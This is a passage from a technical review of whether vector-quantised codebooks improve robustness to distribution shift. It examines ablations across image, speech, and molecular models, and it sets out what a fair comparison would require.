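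Counting the codewords in use on new data is not enough to check coverage. In the rate-distortion study mentioned earlier, Fang and colleagues compared 13 quantisers on the same ImageNet features. Quantisation error had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a standard measure of how unrealistic the reconstructions looked, while the share of codes in use had a correlation of only −0.540. Finite scalar quantisation used every code but had a higher error (0.272) than a moving-average codebook that used 65.5% of its codewords (0.217).

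Evidence of coverage failure in tasks other than reconstruction is mostly indirect. Santhirasekaram and colleagues blamed an incomplete codebook for VQ-UNet's errors on scans from a new hospital. Luu and colleagues found a smaller benefit, about 4 points over three tasks, when their agents learned from stored recordings instead of live practice. They suggest that codebooks fitted to the recordings may not match the situations the agent later meets. They did not measure how far the new observations were from the codewords, though this would be easy.

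### Outliers in the training data

A codebook can also amplify a flaw in its training data. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2022), in *Robust Vector Quantized-Variational Autoencoder*, trained generative models on face photographs, 5% of which showed people in masks. In a sample of ten pictures from an ordinary VQ-VAE, most of the faces were masked. A continuous autoencoder produced only a few masked faces, though its pictures were blurry. Ten pictures are not much evidence, and the separate network that learns which codewords to generate may have caused part of the effect.

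Lai and colleagues address this by training two codebooks, one for normal images and one for outliers. After each pass through the data, the 20% of images with the largest reconstruction errors go to the outlier codebook, and the model generates new images from the normal codebook alone. They report that this works with up to 30% contamination.

Sending a fixed share of images to the outlier codebook is a crude filter. With 5% contamination, at least three quarters of the images sent there are normal. With 30%, at least a third of the outliers are missed. Rare but valuable images, such as a cow on a beach, may also be sent there because their reconstruction errors are large. The method cleans only the training data. If the test data come from a new domain, every test image may be an outlier, and the model has already set aside the codebook meant for outliers.

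### Detail that the new data need

The steadiest tokeniser is often the one that keeps the least. Song and colleagues placed StableToken's quantiser at three depths in the speech encoder and compared the results partway through training:

| Quantiser after layer | Token-change rate in Gaussian noise (%) | Words wrong on clean speech (%) | Emotions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.1 | 2.39 | 66.9 |
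| 16 | 18.7 | 2.22 | 67.4 |
| 24 | 13.7 | 2.52 | 59.5 |

Moving the quantiser from layer 16 to layer 24 makes the tokens steadier and hardly affects transcription, but it lowers the emotion recognition score by 8 points. By layer 24 the encoder has discarded much of the information about pitch and tone of voice, which matters less for working out the words. Someone who tested this tokeniser only on transcription in noise would conclude that the deepest quantiser was the most robust and would miss the drop in emotion recognition.

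The same kind of loss occurs with images. Park and colleagues' token classifiers scored 30 points lower than pixel classifiers on plant and animal species, where the classes differ in fine detail.

Adding codebooks can restore the detail, but it makes the tokens less stable again. Song and colleagues rebuilt speech from SpeechTokenizer's tokens and measured how many words a speech recogniser got wrong. With one codebook, the error rate was 10.4% on an English test set and 75.0% on a Chinese one, perhaps because the first codebook had learned mainly the sounds of English. With eight codebooks, the rates fell to 2.8% and 2.3%, but the share of tokens that change in mild noise rose from 26.7% to 62.1%.

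## Which parts of the design produce the gain?

The stability of speech tokens depends on how many codebooks a tokeniser has and where they sit, and the gains from a codebook depend on similar choices. Researchers rarely add a codebook alone. They usually also add a pretrained encoder, extra parameters, a commitment loss or a second copy of the features, so separating the effects requires an ablation, which removes or swaps one part at a time. In the main ablations, the training of the encoder and codebook makes a large difference and the number of codewords makes a small one. Most of the models also do best when they keep continuous features alongside the codewords, which weakens the case that a strict bottleneck causes the gain. None of these ablations separates the effect of rounding features to codewords from the effects of the losses and training that come with it.

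### Codewords or just extra features?

Mao and colleagues gave their transformer extra features for each image, so the improvement might come from having more features rather than from their being discrete. To check this, they replaced the discrete codewords with continuous features from a convolutional network with the same architecture as the VQ-GAN's encoder. They tried six feature widths, from 64 to 640 dimensions. The table shows the range of results across all six, as accuracy in per cent except for mCE.

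| Input | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 78.73 | 38.15 | 10.39 | 28.60 | 53.51 |
| Pixels and continuous features | 78.29–78.59 | 34.31–34.96 | 9.19–10.47 | 24.85–25.50 | 57.64–58.71 |
| Pixels and codewords | 79.48 | 44.77 | 19.38 | 34.59 | 46.22 |

The continuous features lower accuracy on renditions and sketches by 3 to 4 points. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the model classifies by shape about 30% of the time with these features, 42% with pixels alone, and 62% with codewords. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness requires discrete representations.

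This control rules out the simplest alternative, that any second network would help, but it leaves a large difference in training. The VQ-GAN's encoder learns to reconstruct unlabelled images and then stays frozen while the transformer trains. Mao and colleagues do not say how they trained the continuous network. If it learned from class labels together with the transformer, it could have picked up texture, as ordinary classifiers do. Its scores on renditions and sketches are close to those of the hybrid model that reads ResNet-50 features (33.03% and 25.33%), which would fit this explanation.

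Joint training also hurts the discrete model, which did much worse when Mao and colleagues trained the encoder, codebook and transformer all at once than when they trained them in two separate stages. The continuous features might therefore have failed more because of when and how the network learned them than because they were continuous.

A closer control would keep the frozen VQ-GAN encoder and pass on its output from just before the codebook lookup. Training the transformer in the second stage can change each codeword's vector independently of the others, so the continuous version should also get a small trainable layer that gives it similar flexibility.

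Another of their controls removes the position embeddings, which lowers the codeword-only model's ImageNet accuracy from 78.67% to 16.34%, while the hybrid stays at about 75%. The codeword-only model's strong reliance on patch arrangement therefore does not come from convolution itself. However, each ResNet feature covers a large part of the image and is learned from labels, so the hybrid may need less position information for reasons unrelated to discreteness.

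Extra parameters are not the main explanation either. The Base transformer and the VQ-GAN encoder together have about 110 million parameters, close to the hybrid's 111 million, yet codewords alone reach 48.82% on renditions. They still reach 45.92% with a much smaller, 3-million-parameter encoder. The comparison is less favourable to codewords at the smallest size. The Tiny transformer with codewords scores 32.35% on renditions with nearly 30 million parameters, counting the encoder, while the Small transformer scores 34.39% from pixels with only 22 million.

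### What the encoder learned beforehand

Mao and colleagues also varied the images used to train the encoder and codebook. All the transformers in the next table were trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet, and two of them take only codewords as input.

| Input | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 51.23 | 13.59 | 37.83 | 46.59 | 49.62 |
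| Codewords learned on ImageNet | 51.56 | 14.77 | 41.10 | 33.51 | 55.31 |
| Codewords learned on ImageNet-21K | 55.26 | 19.69 | 44.72 | 36.64 | 45.86 |

The codebook learned on ImageNet-21K adds 4.0 points on renditions, but the one learned on ImageNet adds only 0.3. On corruptions, whether codewords help or hurt depends on the pretraining data. Both codebooks are equally discrete, so at least part of the gain must depend on what the encoder has learned. A codebook learned on ImageNet does help a transformer trained only on ImageNet, so the encoder may need training data at least as varied as the classifier's.

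The exact pretraining loss matters less, and neither of the VQ-GAN's two extra losses is essential. One of them uses features from another network, usually trained on labelled photographs, which could be a hidden source of supervision. But a plain VQ-VAE has neither loss, and its codewords alone reach 46.22% on renditions and 23.36% on stylised images, close to the VQ-GAN's 48.82% and 22.19%. They also give a better mCE (52.20 against 55.21).

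### Discreteness or any bottleneck?

If a codebook helps because it limits information, other limits on information should help too. Liu and colleagues found that VQ did better than Gumbel-softmax on their adding task. But both methods choose from a finite list, so the result doesn't show whether a continuous bottleneck with the same capacity would have worked as well.

VP-VAE, which Zhai and colleagues train with disturbed features in place of a codebook, suggests that it might. The method chooses each disturbance in these steps:

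1. A projection reduces the feature to a short vector z, typically of 16 numbers or fewer.
2. The model keeps a queue S of recent vectors. For a planned codebook of K codewords, it finds the distance from z to its M-th nearest neighbour in the queue, where M = |S|/K. With 10,240 vectors and 1,024 codewords, this is the tenth neighbour.
3. That distance, times a constant, estimates the size of the cell that z would occupy. The model picks a random point within this range.
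4. If real features are common around the new point, z moves there. If they are rarer than around z, the model may leave z where it is.

The decoder learns to handle feature shifts as large as those quantisation later causes. Zhai and colleagues report better reconstructions and more even use of codewords than existing methods achieve. They argue that plain Gaussian noise would not be enough, because it often pushes features into regions where real ones rarely occur.

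For the later layers, quantisation is similar to noise of a particular size. If robustness comes from learning to tolerate that noise, a model might become robust without a codebook. VP-VAE does not show whether this is true, because its reported benefits are in reconstruction and token use, not accuracy under distribution shift.

A direct test could give the noise and the codebook the same capacity. Suppose the features fill a region of volume V evenly, and noise moves each one to a random point in a surrounding patch of volume V/K. Leaving aside the edges of the region, the noisy feature carries

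log₂ V − log₂(V/K) = log₂ K

bits about the original, which is also the limit for a codebook with K codewords. With K = 1,024, both carry 10 bits. The noise would have to stay on at test time, or the limit would disappear. If the codebook still did better on shifted data, limited capacity could not be the reason.

Experiments on text give some evidence that a bottleneck need not be discrete to produce a gain. The noise bottleneck of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which has no codebook, gained 5.5 points on average across 15 datasets.

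In the speech recognition experiments of Łańcucki and colleagues, the best quantised model beat the model without a codebook by 1.8 points, which they credit to the regularising effect of the bottleneck. But they left other regularisation out of all their models to see clearly how the codebook trains, although they say a dataset this small would normally need it. Ordinary regularisation such as dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, might have closed the gap. The test data also came from the same collection of read news articles as the training data, so the result concerns overfitting and not distribution shift.

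### Replacing the features or adding to them

Yang and colleagues built up their model for corrupted photographs one part at a time:

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| Codeword replaces the feature | 74.3 | 50.1 |
| Codeword added to the feature | 74.7 | 48.9 |
| Codeword concatenated with the feature | 76.2 | 45.7 |
| Concatenated, with self-attention | 76.6 | 43.1 |

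A strict codebook improves the mCE by 3.6 points. Keeping the continuous feature alongside the codeword improves it by another 4.4, and self-attention by a further 2.6. Yang and colleagues reason that the feature and the codeword each carry useful information that the other lacks, and that replacing the feature with the codeword, or adding the two together, loses or blurs some of it.

The experiments never test self-attention without a codebook, so self-attention alone might have helped the ordinary ResNet-50 just as much. Concatenation also doubles the inputs to the following layers, from 2,048 to 4,096. No experiment concatenates a second continuous feature instead, which would show how much of the 4.4-point gain comes from this extra width.

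*Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* reports a similar comparison for iMoLD, whose residual connection adds the continuous feature back to the codeword. The scores use the same measures as before, and higher is better.

| Setting | Codeword plus feature | Codeword only | Feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold, covariate shift | 72.93 | 72.40 | 70.18 |
| HIV, scaffold, concept shift | 74.32 | 73.03 | 72.88 |
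| PCBA, size, covariate shift | 18.02 | 17.37 | 17.88 |
| PCBA, size, concept shift | 18.21 | 12.99 | 17.37 |

On HIV, codewords alone do at least as well as continuous features alone. On PCBA they do worse, and under the concept shift the score drops by more than 5 points, falling below the 15.60 that ordinary training achieves. The paper attributes this to PCBA's larger size and more complex task. A model that predicts 128 laboratory results probably needs more detail about each atom than one that predicts a single result.

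Mao and colleagues varied the mixture more finely by changing the size of the pixel token that accompanies each 256-number codeword. The last row has no codewords.

| Numbers in the pixel token | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.67 | 48.82 | 39.10 | 14.77 | 55.21 |
| 8 | 79.05 | 46.08 | 34.67 | 15.15 | 48.42 |
| 32 | 79.48 | 44.77 | 34.59 | 17.20 | 46.22 |
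| 128 | 80.04 | 41.96 | 31.65 | 17.80 | 49.58 |
| All pixels | 78.73 | 38.15 | 28.60 | 16.92 | 53.51 |

Using only codewords works best on renditions and sketches, where nearly every increase in the size of the pixel token lowers accuracy somewhat. This is good evidence that codewords help by leaving out texture. On corruptions, however, adding a pixel token of just eight continuous numbers lowers the mCE by 6.8 points, and the best results come from combining codewords with pixel information.

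Eight continuous numbers can in principle carry far more than the 10 bits of a codeword, so the full model has no strict limit on information. The same is true of iMoLD and of Yang and colleagues' model. All three do best on most of their tests when continuous features are present, so a strict bottleneck cannot be causing those gains. The codeword seems more likely to serve as a second, coarser description that the model can use when the detailed one is unreliable. Which parts of the design produce the gain also depends on the distribution shift, as Mao and colleagues' tests on textured and textureless images show.

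How the pixel token and codeword are combined also matters. In Mao and colleagues' model, adding them gives an mCE of 50.85 and scores 40.68% on renditions, both worse than with concatenation, possibly because later layers cannot separate the two after they are summed. The worst option was a learned gate that scales the pixel token, which lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy to 74.59%. iMoLD uses addition, and its ablation does not include concatenation.

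### How many codewords?

Mao and colleagues tested three codebook sizes, using the smaller encoder and no pixel tokens:

| Codewords | Bits per patch | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-A | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 76.63 | 45.92 | 21.95 | 10.68 | 58.64 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 77.31 | 47.04 | 21.33 | 11.37 | 57.26 |
| 8,192 | 13 | 77.04 | 46.58 | 20.94 | 11.00 | 57.89 |

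Accuracy on stylised images falls slightly as the codebook grows, which fits the idea that a tighter bottleneck discards more texture. The middle size does best on most of the other tests. The differences between codebook sizes are at most 1.4 points in the table and could be partly chance, since each score appears to come from a single run. Replacing the small encoder with the standard one improves the mCE by 3.4 points and accuracy on renditions by 2.9, so encoder quality matters more than codebook size in this range.

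The range of codebook sizes is also narrow, since an eightfold increase adds only 3 bits per code. The number of codewords in use may be smaller than the nominal size. Park and colleagues' tokeniser, for example, used only 391 of its 8,192 codewords on ImageNet. Codebooks with 16 or 64 entries would provide a stronger test of the capacity argument.

For iMoLD, the researchers chose among codebook sizes from 100 to 10,000. On HIV with a covariate shift by scaffold, the score tends to rise with codebook size and then fall slightly. They settled on 500 codewords for the smallest datasets (2,700 to 5,200 training molecules) and 10,000 for PCBA (150,000 to 270,000). This roughly fits Vuong's theory, in which larger codebooks need more data. The match is loose, though, because three datasets with 22,000 to 37,000 molecules got 1,000 codewords, while the HIV datasets, which are mostly smaller, got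 4,000.

### Where to put the codebook

Liu and colleagues quantise the messages between the parts of a model. To test whether this location matters, they instead quantised either the inputs or the updates to each module's state in the modular recurrent network. On the adding task, both variants outperformed the continuous network, but by much less than quantised messages did.

When a network has to remember a sum, its state must hold a precise number for hundreds of steps, so rounding the state's updates loses information that the answer depends on. The messages may need far less precision. In the step-by-step algorithms of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, by contrast, discrete states were essential because the correct state at each step was one of a few options.

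In the graph network, Liu and colleagues normally quantise the sum of the messages that reach a node. When they instead quantised each message before summing, the results were significantly worse and varied widely between runs.

One possible reason is that the rounding errors add up. For example, with the three-codeword table of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), a node might receive four messages, each equal to (0.3, 0). If each message is rounded before summing, the result is (0, 0). The true sum is (1.2, 0), which rounds to (2, 0), so the error is 1.2 when rounding first and 0.8 when rounding last. With real codebooks the errors may partly cancel, but rounding last also gives the node a codeword it has received before, whereas a sum of four codewords may be a vector it has never received.

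Liu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that quantised messages encourage each part of the model to work more independently, but they do not test this separately. These comparisons also all test the codebook in one kind of model, on one or two tasks, so they are little help in deciding, for example, how deep in an image classifier to place a codebook.

### How to train the codebook

In the speech experiments of Łańcucki and colleagues, the codebook hurt performance with plain training but improved it with the best training method. A study that tested only one of these methods would have missed that the codebook's effect depends on how the model is trained.

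The moving average did better than gradient descent with a tenfold codebook learning rate. But gradient descent with periodic k-means did better still, so the moving average is not essential. Liu and colleagues also used gradient descent, starting from k-means centres, and still saw gains under distribution shift. Łańcucki and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen learning rate or γ can make the model worse than plain VQ, so both rules need tuning.

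Reconstruction scores reflect these differences only weakly. On scanned handwriting, the best training method raised the perplexity from 322 to 2,446, out of 4,096 codewords, but reduced the reconstruction loss only from 0.213 to 0.200 bits per pixel. On small colour photographs, faster codebook learning changed the loss by less than 0.02 bits out of nearly 5. Someone who tuned a codebook on reconstruction alone might therefore miss a problem that severely harms a classifier.

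The commitment loss alone may produce part of the gain. Removing it from iMoLD gives scores of 70.20 and 71.98 on HIV and 17.24 and 17.68 on PCBA. Two of these four scores are higher than those of the version without a codebook, by only 0.02 and 0.31 points, and the other two are lower. Results on the HIV covariate shift also vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.07 compared with 2.29 for the full model.

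The commitment loss pulls features towards shared centres, which could regularise the encoder even if the later layers never received a codeword. In Long and colleagues' experiment on PACS, adding the commitment loss to fixed random codewords raised accuracy by 0.7 points, which gives this idea some support. Zhai and colleagues cite earlier work on speech in which a random, frozen codebook gave competitive representations, so the exact positions of the codewords may not matter much either.

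iMoLD would make this easy to test. Its output is the feature plus the codeword, so one could keep the commitment loss and the codebook updates but pass on only the feature. Any gain that remained would come from the pull towards the centres and not from the rounding.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would use the same pretrained encoder for every version of the model and change only what comes after it. The versions would be the continuous feature, the continuous feature with the commitment loss, the continuous feature with noise of matching capacity, and the codeword, each with and without a second continuous channel. If concatenation or attention adds parameters, the continuous version should get the same number of extra parameters. Yang and colleagues' full model is more than twice the size of its baseline, so their main comparison does not control for parameter count.

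Augmentation and training time also affect the results. Mao and colleagues used the same augmentation for pixels and codewords, which is fair but may not be the best choice for pixels. A pixel model with a different combination reached 18.80% on ImageNet-A, above the 17.20% of their full model. It was still far behind the full model on renditions, at 38.34%, so tuning the baseline better would not remove the main result. They also found that training for 800 epochs instead of 300 improved the Base transformer with only codewords by up to one percentage point, but made their other models worse.

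The number of runs should depend on how much the scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% threshold, each version needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. On HIV, σ is often about 2 points, so detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 63 runs of each version. The iMoLD paper's ten runs are more than most studies report, but too few for the gains of 0.6 points that it found when adding the codebook to ordinary training. On PACS, where Long and colleagues report a variation of about 0.2 points, two or three runs would be enough for a gain of that size.

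Finally, the test domains should play no part in choosing the model. Mao and colleagues chose a pixel token of 32 numbers because it gave the best overall robustness on the benchmarks they report. With 32, 64 or 128 numbers, the full model beats the pixel-only model on all seven shifted test sets, but with 8 or 16 it falls behind on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. The main finding holds at every width, with gains on renditions, sketches, stylised images and corruptions, but the claim of improvement on every benchmark depends on the width chosen. Liu and colleagues avoided tuning on the test domains by validating on a different version of each shift.
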